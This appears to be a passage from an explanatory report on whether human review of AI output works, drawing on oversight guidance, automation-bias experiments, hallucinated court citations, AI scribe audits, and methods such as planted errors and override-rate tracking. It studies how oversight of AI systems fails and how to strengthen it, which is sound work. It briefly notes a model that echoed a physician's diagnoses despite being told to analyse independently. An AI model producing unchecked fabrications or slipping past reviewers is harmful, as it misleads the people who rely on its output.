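One argument against detailed rules is that following them takes staff time. A bank may have hundreds of AI features, many of them in ordinary office software. If it has to document a tool that tidies meeting notes as thoroughly as one that assesses borrowers, it will spend less time on the latter. Detailed rules can also go out of date. The European Commission drafted the EU's list in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use and before agents could make payments, which probably helps explain why the list doesn't mention such agents.

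Flexible rules leave institutions unsure how much supervision is enough. This difficulty shows in the FSB's consultation, where the FSB asks whether the practices are comprehensive and clear and also whether they are flexible enough for future types of AI, two aims that are in tension.

In Singapore, the industry has written much of the detail itself. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms worked on a toolkit that MAS published on 20 March 2026, with a handbook and case studies, according to Digital Policy Alert. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS declined to commit to making a separate framework for supervising agents mandatory. Many firms seem to want detailed advice but would rather not have a regulator enforce it. That is reasonable while the technology is changing quickly, provided somebody checks that firms follow the advice.

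The opposite objection is that proportionate rules let institutions rate their own risk. A higher tier means more tests, more reviewers and a later launch, so the team launching a system has a reason to rate it low. It can do so without lying, for example by describing the credit memo as "a first draft for the loan officer" and omitting that officers change the recommendation in only one case out of fifty.

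New York City's audit law for hiring tools gives this worry some support, since employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them and few appear to have published an audit. All four sets of rules described here share some of this weakness, because the institution or its supplier makes the first classification.

There are partial remedies. The bank's risk department can set the tier instead of the project team. A supervisor can compare several banks' ratings for the same kind of use and question any that is unusually low. The supervisor can also inspect a few uses in the lowest tier, where a wrong rating does the most damage because nobody is checking. Publishing the questionnaire, as Canada does, would also help, though banks would probably object that it reveals commercial secrets.

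Ratings also go out of date. The FSB recommends repeating the assessment at regular intervals, after an incident, and when an institution decides to extend a use to critical operations. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), a reader's letter in the Singapore newspaper The Business Times, argues that keeping a human in the loop isn't a sufficient control for agents by itself. It also argues that as agents take on new tasks, banks should revisit whether the points at which cases go to a person still match the risks.

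### What makes oversight meaningful

A bank can have almost no effective supervision even if it assigns a person to check every decision. The FSB calls oversight meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and contrasts this with oversight that exists only to satisfy a checklist.

Reviewers' ability to supervise depends first on what they can see. A complaint handler who gets only the summary can't discover that it omits the death, however experienced she is. She needs the letter beside it, and she needs to know what the assistant tends to get wrong, such as facts in the last paragraph. The FSB advises institutions buying a system to find out whether its design allows this kind of supervision. If a bank discovers only after signing the contract that reviewers can't open the source documents, it has little chance of fixing the problem.

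Authority means that a reviewer can reject an output and have the rejection take effect. If a loan officer needs a manager's permission to depart from the memo's recommendation, but not to follow it, the bank has made it easier to agree. An employee who sees the customer assistant quoting last year's fees to everyone should also be able to switch it off, even at nine in the evening.

Reviewers also need enough time, which the FSB's list omits, and the other conditions achieve little without it. Suppose it takes 90 minutes to check a credit memo against the borrower's accounts, and the bank has four reviewers, each with six hours a day for this work. Together they can properly check 16 memos a day. If the assistant drafts 60 a day, they have only 24 minutes for each, but the bank's records will still show that a qualified person approved every one. The bank should therefore work out how many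 memos its reviewers can check before it decides how many to generate.

Incentives can undermine supervision. If the bank judges reviewers by how many cases they close, stopping to investigate makes them look less efficient than finding nothing wrong. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. It also recommends that a system's designers not be the ones who monitor it after deployment, since they may be reluctant to find fault with their own work.

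The FSB advises institutions to investigate when reviewers consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, or when their overrides suggest a wider problem. This is sensible, but approval rates are hard to interpret. If five of 500 memos contain a serious error, a reviewer who catches all five still approves 99% of the memos, only one percentage point less than a reviewer who approves everything unread. The institution needs to know which memos were wrong to tell these reviewers apart.

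## Do human reviewers catch a model's errors?

Human reviewers catch some errors and miss others, so an institution that relies on them needs a rough idea of how many they miss. Suppose 5% of the complaint assistant's summaries contain a serious error, and handlers catch and correct 60% of those. The share that is still wrong after review is

$$5\% \times (1 - 0.60) = 2\%$$

Out of 10,000 summaries, 500 start out wrong, the handlers correct 300, and 200 go into the files with a handler's approval.

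Reviewers can also spoil output that was right. If $e$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that reviewers correct, and $s$ the share of right outputs that they change to something wrong, the error rate after review is

$$r = e(1-c) + (1-e)s$$

If the handlers introduce errors into 1% of the good summaries, the final error rate is about 3% instead of 2%. If they do so for more than about 3.2%, review adds more errors than it removes. For a system that is wrong only 1% of the time, that threshold is about 0.6%, so reviewers have to be more careful about overruling a better system.

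The catch rate can also change when the system changes. A handler who finds a mistake in every twentieth summary has a reason to keep looking, but may stop if mistakes turn up only every few weeks. If a better model made errors in only 2% of summaries, but the handlers came to trust it and caught none, the bank's customers would be no better off than before.

### Why checking a draft differs from writing one

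Researchers first described automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, in aviation. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey explained it mainly by how people divide their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites that review and adds that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible.

The bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls errors of commission and omission. A handler makes an error of commission if she leaves "£25" in a summary although the letter in front of her gives £35. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't send the widow's case to the bereavement team because the summary didn't prompt her to.

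A handler who writes her own summary has to read the letter and decide what matters in it. If she checks a draft instead, she can look for each of its statements in the letter. She finds that the fee and date match and approves the summary without reaching the paragraph about the husband. This may also explain part of the gap between the blind and non-blind scores of CAT, the consultation tool.

A language model's mistakes are usually written fluently, which removes a useful warning sign. When a trainee misunderstands a case, the draft is often clumsy as well, and an experienced supervisor learns to slow down at the clumsy parts. Losing that sign plausibly makes automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested the idea directly.

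### Physicians who received wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether training protects people from being misled by a model's errors. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

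Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

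These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice, so the effect on the other three was probably about twice as large. However, the advice was wrong half the time, much more often than in any system a hospital would knowingly buy. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it shows that trained physicians follow wrong advice, but not that they would have done better without it.

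Experience helps reviewers somewhat in catching a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

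Two 2026 experiments with AI that reads tissue images suggest that the damage depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw the AI's estimate. In 560 assessments they switched sides 67 times, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. Time pressure didn't make such switches more common, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

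In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. After using it, pathologists became less accurate in 32 observations (0.6%) and more accurate in a larger number. A reviewer who always agrees with a system does little harm if it is nearly always right, but adds little protection when it is wrong.

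### When the advice comes with sources

Many institutions ask for citations so that reviewers can check an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) examined how physicians use such citations. They built CORA, a retrieval system that answers dermatology questions and links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

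Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of them. They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that no source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did.

The study's numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves. Physicians already persuaded by the wrong answer may have rated its sources more generously, so the study doesn't prove that the citations caused the change. Still, it gives reason not to treat source links alone as a safeguard. In the earlier example, the grant page supported every claim in a misleading answer, and a reviewer who followed the link would probably have become more confident in that answer.

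### Choosing candidates with a biased assistant

Employers often keep a person in the hiring process partly to catch discrimination. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard at the University of Washington with 528 Americans recruited online, most of whom had little or no hiring experience. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so a participant who rejected that candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

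The researchers used a simulated AI, which let them set its bias exactly. For high-status jobs, participants favoured the White candidates about 49% of the time without AI. The figure rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the bias was moderate, participants reproduced it almost exactly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor quality often followed them.

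This is partly a result of the study's design. If four candidates are equally good and time is short, following the AI is a natural way to break the tie and doesn't lower the quality of the shortlist. Participants also saw too few sets of candidates to detect a pattern of discrimination. But real shortlisting is similar, because recruiters often have more good applicants than interview places and each recruiter sees only part of the pattern.

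Professionals behaved differently in a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The study recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs, and were paid according to how well one of the applicants they chose had done on a test.

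Some participants worked alone. Others saw grades from one of two versions of a conventional statistical model, not a language model. The "generic" version used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" version ignored both. The researchers told participants which version they had, and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were equally likely to follow the fair and generic versions, so the warning made little difference. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. With the fair version this preference disappeared, and with the generic version they favoured men. Human oversight therefore failed to stop the discrimination, although participants often went against the model's grades. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

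Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Participants may have behaved differently in the two studies because the material differed. Wilson's participants had no good reason to prefer one qualified candidate over another, while the European professionals had written down their preferences beforehand and could see differences in age, income and education. A bank can't assume its reviewers will err in only one direction, and the same reviewers may follow the system on one kind of case and overrule it on another.

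### When people make a better system worse

Most participants in the European study would have earned more by always following the model. The model probably had an unfair advantage because it had learned from the same applicants' results, but other research has found the same problem.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, most from before language models were in wide use. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. Decisions tended to get worse, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed a small average gain that may have been due to chance.

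Chanda and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, which makes it possible to compare four ways of deciding:

| Who decides | Right answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| Someone who always knew which of the two to believe | 692 | 94.0% |

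The physician and CORA were both wrong in only 44 decisions (last row), so a team that used the right answer whenever either had it would have been wrong only in those. Instead, the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, a catch rate of 34%, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where CORA was right, or about 10%. The formula gives an error rate after review of 17.4%, compared with 12.5% for CORA alone.

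This doesn't mean a hospital should let CORA decide. The questions came from public exam collections that its language model may have seen in training. On open-ended questions about cases published after the training ended, a version of CORA built on Llama 4 was right only 62% of the time, which makes a good reviewer much more necessary.

In most medical trials of language models, physicians with AI did better than physicians without it, but the trials do not consistently show that a physician improves on the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) was an early exception to the first finding. Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to physicians' scores, although GPT-4 did well alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave its opinion either before or after the physician.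 Physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone.

Written cases favour the AI because everything relevant is already in the text. A physician in a clinic can notice that a patient is short of breath, and a complaint handler may have spoken to the complainant on the phone. People add most when they know something the system doesn't, but few experiments allow for that.

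Automation bias may also be weaker in real work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to tell specialists' notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, and it did little better than chance. They consider this compelling evidence that the specialists weren't simply adopting the AI's assessments. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the notes would also look alike if the AI usually suggested what the specialist would have written anyway.

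### Court filings

In all these experiments, people looked at the AI's output and knew where it came from. In practice, institutions often rely on a signature, assuming that people will check a document they are personally responsible for. Courts are a good test of this assumption because a lawyer who signs a false filing can lose money or even a career, and checking whether a cited case exists takes only minutes.

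The leading English judgment is *Ayinde*, which the High Court gave on 6 June 2025 on two cases. In one, a barrister in a housing claim against the London borough of Haringey had cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied using AI, but the court thought she had either used it or deliberately invented the cases. In the other, 18 of 45 cited authorities didn't exist. The solicitor had relied on legal research his client had done with AI. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that guidance alone was not enough to prevent such misuse.

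In 2026, a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Search engines now put generated answers above their results, so lawyers can encounter AI-generated text even if their firm forbids them to use chatbots.

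Judges have made the same mistake. In October 2025, two federal judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that their staff had used AI to draft orders that the judges later had to withdraw or replace. An intern used ChatGPT for one order and a law clerk used Perplexity for the other, and the courts issued both drafts before the usual checks. In Georgia, a trial judge signed an order, apparently drafted by one side's lawyer, that relied on two non-existent cases. An appeal court overturned it in June 2025.

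The physicians in Qazi's experiment considered the advice and misjudged it, while most of these lawyers and judges seem not to have checked at all. A signature records who is responsible for a document, but it doesn't give that person time to read it. When several people work on a draft, each may also assume that another has checked it.

### Why sanctions haven't ended the problem

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

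Courts have punished some offenders severely. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company that analysed the database in October, describes a federal appeal court that suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, and a case in Oregon that cost more than $110,000. Such severe penalties are unusual. Of 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction. Where an entry gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000. A busy firm might tolerate that cost if it expected to be caught rarely.

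Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers. Litigants representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries and 64 of the 100 confirmed or suspected British cases in Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. No professional body can discipline them, and many have probably never heard of the earlier sanctions. Without a chatbot, they may have no legal help.

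Sanctions also can't deter someone who believes the document is sound. Specialist legal tools encourage that belief, but a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from the products it tested. Getting caught doesn't always make people check. In *ai hallucinations*, Masnick describes an American legal team that had to correct a brief with fake cases in June 2026. The corrected version contained more fake cases.

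### Why case counts don't give a rate

The number of decisions in the database could rise even as lawyers become more careful. If the number of filings written with AI doubled and the share containing a fake case fell by 40%, the number of filings with a fake case would still rise by 20%. Nobody knows how many filings use AI, so nobody can calculate that share.

The count is incomplete because a fake citation enters the database only if an opponent or a judge notices it, the court discusses it in a decision, and someone finds the decision. Vaquill explains that the entries include warnings and some disputed cases as well as sanctions. The United States has about two-thirds of the entries, partly because its courts publish more than most. Lee warns that the British figures can't show whether lawyers or litigants in person make more errors.

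Robert reports that hallucination cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models. Charlotin also thinks hallucinations are not a major problem overall, which is reasonable given that American courts alone receive tens of millions of cases a year.

Some of the decline may disappear as more decisions are found. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, the database now holds about 940 decisions from before 2026, over 200 more than it did at the end of 2025. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. Better models may also make different kinds of errors. A model that no longer invents cases can still misdescribe a real one, and an opponent who only checks that the case exists won't notice.

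A court could estimate how often false authorities reach a judge, including those that nobody challenged, by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. This would still not show which filings had used AI.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Outside the courts, no opposing party has a reason to look for mistakes. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review, written by Deloitte for about A$440,000, of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that the review cited publications that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

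The department published a corrected version of the review in October 2025, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a version of GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but readers had less reason to trust the recommendations because nobody had checked the references supporting them.

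The review had passed through a large consultancy and a government department before publication. Rudge caught the errors because he knew the field and noticed a book attributed to a colleague who had never written it. A reviewer without that knowledge would have had to look up each reference, which is tedious and not part of an ordinary reading.

### Clinical notes that doctors sign

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the record, and hospitals rely on the doctor to correct the draft and sign it. Some mistakes are easy to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe used by Dutch cardiologists turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care". A wrong dose of pantoprazole would be much harder to notice.

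*One note in three* (2026) tested three scribe products already in use on the same 142 consultations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes had at least one verified failure, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. The failure rate falls to about 25% if invented dates and identity details, which a real patient record would have supplied, are excluded. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The researchers work for a company that evaluates AI, so they have an interest in showing that such checks are needed.

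Other publications give much lower figures. *Beyond human ears* mentions hallucination rates of around 1% to 3% and notes that results depend on the method. A study that counts only invented statements will miss omissions, which made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three audits that Fox and colleagues cite.

Error counts also depend on who does the counting. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated the errors in 356 of them. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on clinicians to audit their own notes. A doctor who overlooks a missing allergy when she reads a draft will probably leave it out of the survey too, so this method undercounts the errors that reviewers miss.

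All these figures describe drafts. There is much less evidence about signed notes, which are the ones the next doctor reads. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors. If doctors did equally well with the notes in the census, and each faulty note had one failure, between 21% and 24% of signed notes would still be faulty. This estimate is rough, because a doctor may remember what the draft left out just after seeing the patient, but not when signing thirty notes at the end of the day.

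In Biro's study, physicians missed omissions about as often as other errors, and they caught few of either. This counts against the idea that people find omissions especially hard to spot. LLM judges, however, do find them harder. Fox and colleagues had eight versions of an LLM judge score pairs of notes that were identical except that one contained an error. The judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would have given 50%. A hospital that adds such an automatic check after its doctors' review would therefore get little help with omissions, the most common type of error.

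## What makes human review work better?

A change to the review process is worth making if it helps reviewers catch more of the system's errors without leading them to spoil more of its good output. The evidence for most of the plausible changes is mixed, and much of it comes from older systems that only classify cases or images.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Suppose the bank's software hides the assistant's summary until the complaint handler has listed the important facts in the letter. She has to read as far as the paragraph about the husband's death, and will probably notice when the summary omits it. Designers call this cognitive forcing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a version in which a person sees the same input as the system and must make her own prediction before seeing the system's.

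*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites research on one-off decisions in which forcing people to think before accepting an AI's advice reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three designs of this kind failed, particularly among people who dislike effortful thinking.

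*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial mentioned earlier, in which 70 American physicians consulted a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after diagnosing written cases themselves. Those who consulted it first scored 85% on average, those who answered first scored 82%, and physicians without AI scored 75%. The three-point gap between the first two groups could easily be chance. However, physicians who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

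This is only weak evidence against judging first. Because the model did so well alone, physicians who followed it usually benefited. Judging first should help most when the advice is wrong, and no wrong advice was deliberately included in the trial.

The trial also exposed a flaw in the design. Physicians who answered before using the model pasted their answers into it along with the case. Although instructed to analyse the case independently, the model listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) studied the same influence in eight models and found that it can help or harm. A second opinion is a poor check if it repeats the first, so the bank's assistant should write its summary without access to the handler's notes.

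Listing the facts first takes nearly as long as writing the summary, so the bank might require it only for serious complaints and a random sample of the rest.

### Showing sources and confidence

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sources and explanations help people reject wrong answers. In the experiment, 308 Americans answered difficult factual questions after seeing a language model's answer, which was wrong half the time.

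| What came with the wrong answer | Participants who agreed with it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% |
| An explanation | 83% |
| Links to sources | 68% |
| Both | 77% |

Sources helped, but about two-thirds of people still accepted the wrong answer, and adding an explanation cancelled most of the benefit. Of the 308 participants, 189 didn't open any of the source links. When the model was wrong, those who opened at least one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. Some of that gap may exist because more careful people are more likely to open links.

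The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted the wrong answer. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who thought a source supported the wrong answer usually abandoned their own correct answer. Sources therefore seem to help when they expose an error and can do harm when they appear to confirm it.

Checking also has to be easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying an answer took less effort than working it out. The bank could link each statement in a summary to the sentence it came from. Those links would lead the handler only to what the summary includes, so to help her find omissions, the software could instead highlight the parts of the letter that the summary doesn't use. The bank would need to test this.

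A confidence score helps only if it is lower when the system is wrong. A system that shows 99% beside every answer gives a reviewer no reason to check any of them more closely. Kim and colleagues report that earlier experiments highlighted uncertain passages or added phrases such as "I'm not sure", and that only some of these methods helped.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

Suppose again that 500 of the assistant's 10,000 summaries contain a serious error. Software flags the 2,000 least certain summaries, which include 300 of the 500 with errors. Handlers now read a fifth as many summaries, and 15% of those have an error instead of 5%, which should help them stay alert. If they catch 80% of the errors they see, they correct 240 of the 500.

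If handlers read all 10,000 summaries and caught 60% of the errors, they would correct 300. Flagging is far more efficient, but handlers never see 200 of the errors, so even perfect handlers could catch no more than 60% of the total. The bank has to check some unflagged summaries to learn what the flags miss.

How well it works to review only flagged outputs depends on the score used to flag them. The token probabilities of the consultation tool CAT would be almost useless for this because they were nearly always very high. The Department for Transport suggests future versions could flag responses on which CAT's several model runs disagree. Until the bank has a score that works, it could send letters to human reviewers based on features it already knows cause trouble, such as handwriting.

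### Delays, training and workload

A bank could disable the "approve" button for 30 seconds. The handler might read the letter during that time, or just wait. The closest evidence is from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and that neither forcing them to wait before answering nor showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at solved this.

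Extra time may still help if people use it to check something. In one trial described in *AI Consilium*, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than those without it, but also took longer. The bank could ask the handler to copy the disputed amount from the letter, which she can't do without opening it. That would guard against a wrong amount, but not against errors in the rest of the summary.

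Training alone is a weak safeguard. The physicians in Qazi's trial had completed 20 hours of training and still followed wrong advice. CAT's users found in-person training helpful, but the department didn't measure whether it made them more accurate. One user asked to be told about the tool's limitations so they would know what to watch for. That seems sensible, and the bank could train handlers on real mistakes its own assistant has made instead of giving them general warnings about AI.

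The case for limiting reviewers' workload is strong but mostly indirect. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that people accept output without verifying it when a task demands more time and attention than they have. In simulations cited by *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, editing 30 notes would take a doctor two and a quarter hours.

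### Adding a second reader

If two handlers each catch 60% of errors, and do so independently, together they catch

$$1 - (1-0.6)^2 = 84\%$$

In practice, two handlers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half the errors are easy and each handler catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each handler catches 30%. Each handler catches 60% of all errors, but the two together catch only 75%.

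Becker and colleagues report conflicting results on whether a second reader reduces misses in visual search, and warn that the cost may be prohibitive. A second reader should at least work without seeing the first reader's decision, which may influence their own. CAT's researchers agreed almost perfectly when they checked each other's finished labels.

A second review by a language model costs less than one by a person, but models also miss errors, especially those that depend on context. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), models reviewing documents, code and scripts in a fresh session caught 48% of factual errors but only 13% of errors that depended on context. A second review in the same session didn't improve detection overall. A model might be useful for checking the amounts and dates in a summary, which would give the handler more time to look for what is missing.

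### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

The bank can measure how many errors its handlers catch by planting errors in accurate summaries. An experienced colleague makes the changes, and the software mixes the altered summaries into the normal queue, records what the handlers do and removes those summaries before they reach a customer's file. Handlers should know that the bank does this, but not which summaries it has altered.

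If the handlers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. A standard 95% interval, with $\hat{p} = 0.6$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

or roughly 50% to 69%. This is precise enough to show that the team misses many errors. It isn't enough to rank individuals. A handler who catches 6 of 10 has an interval of about 31% to 83%, so the bank would need to collect results for months before judging her.

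The bank should also include summaries that experts have confirmed are good and count how many the handlers make worse, because planted errors don't measure how often handlers "correct" something that was right.

Airports have used this method for years. Their software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real baggage, and many European airports retrain screeners who miss too many. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports how 51 screeners rated 600 of these images. After the researchers adjusted for how they chose the images, 34% looked unrealistic in some way, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If planted threats are easier to spot than real ones, the catch rate overstates how well screeners detect real threats.

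Planted errors in text have the same weakness. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers by inserting 100 errors into psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that the models found nearly all of them. To make the errors harder to find, the researchers also had to delete information, such as the sentence explaining how a key measure was calculated.

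*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changed numbers, reversed conclusions and strengthened claims, for example by replacing "performs comparably" with "consistently surpasses" when comparing a method to others. A bank could make similar alterations, such as changing £35 to £25, turning "the customer asked for an apology" into "the bank apologised", and deleting the mention of a bereavement. It would be better to reuse real mistakes that experts found by reading letters without seeing the summaries, in about the proportions in which they occur.

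Planting errors can also improve the review itself. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. Later experiments suggested that this worked mainly by making the target seem more common, and that it helped much less with targets unlike the planted ones. Handlers do a different task, but the result suggests a risk in planting only wrong amounts, since handlers might learn to check the amounts and still miss the deaths.

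### Why the override rate isn't enough

Many institutions track the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is easy to calculate but, like the approval rate, can be read in more than one way. If handlers never change a good summary, an assistant that gets 2% of summaries wrong and handlers who catch 90% of those errors produce an override rate of 1.8%, with 0.2% of all summaries left wrong. If the assistant gets 9% wrong and handlers catch 20% of those, the override rate is also 1.8%, but 7.2% of all summaries are left wrong. A falling override rate could mean that the model has improved or that handlers have stopped reading the summaries.

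The catch rate from planted errors helps separate these possibilities. If handlers correct 300 of 10,000 summaries and catch 60% of planted errors, the assistant probably made about 300 ÷ 0.6 = 500 errors, of which 200 remain. With the interval of 50% to 69%, the number remaining could be about 130 to 300. If handlers catch only 40% of real errors because they are harder to spot than planted ones, 450 remain.

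Overrides are worth recording. The Financial Stability Board recommends analysing patterns in them to improve both the system and its oversight. If ten handlers correct the same outdated fee, for instance, engineers should fix the fault at its source.

The institution should also calculate the override rate separately for each kind of decision. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of a hiring manager who carefully weighs the successful candidate's score and responses but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. In the ICO's view, the click isn't meaningful human involvement, so the rejection needs the legal safeguards for automated decisions. An overall override rate could look acceptable even if the manager never questioned a low score.

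### Where the CAT team put its reviewers

The Department for Transport requires people to check CAT's list of themes, but a formal check of the labels on individual responses is optional. A missing theme matters more because CAT can't assign it to any response, whereas one wrong label barely changes a percentage that officials already treat as an estimate. This reasoning wouldn't hold for complaints, where a single wrong label can harm a customer.

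Officials check the list by reading a random sample of responses and looking for themes CAT has missed. The department built a calculator that suggests how many responses to read. The department simulated 200,000 reviews of invented consultations, varying the number of responses, the number of themes and how common each theme was. It then fitted a statistical model to predict when a sample would contain at least 95% of the themes.

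In the department's example, a consultation has 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, each theme appears in at least 5% of responses, and no response contains more than five. The calculator recommends reading 120. A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. The chance that a theme found in exactly 5% of responses never appears in a random sample of 120 is

$$0.95^{120} \approx 0.2\%$$

If all 15 themes are that rare and appear independently, the chance of missing at least one is

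$$1 - (1 - 0.95^{120})^{15} \approx 3\%$$

This meets the department's target of about 95% confidence. By the simpler method, 111 responses would be just enough.

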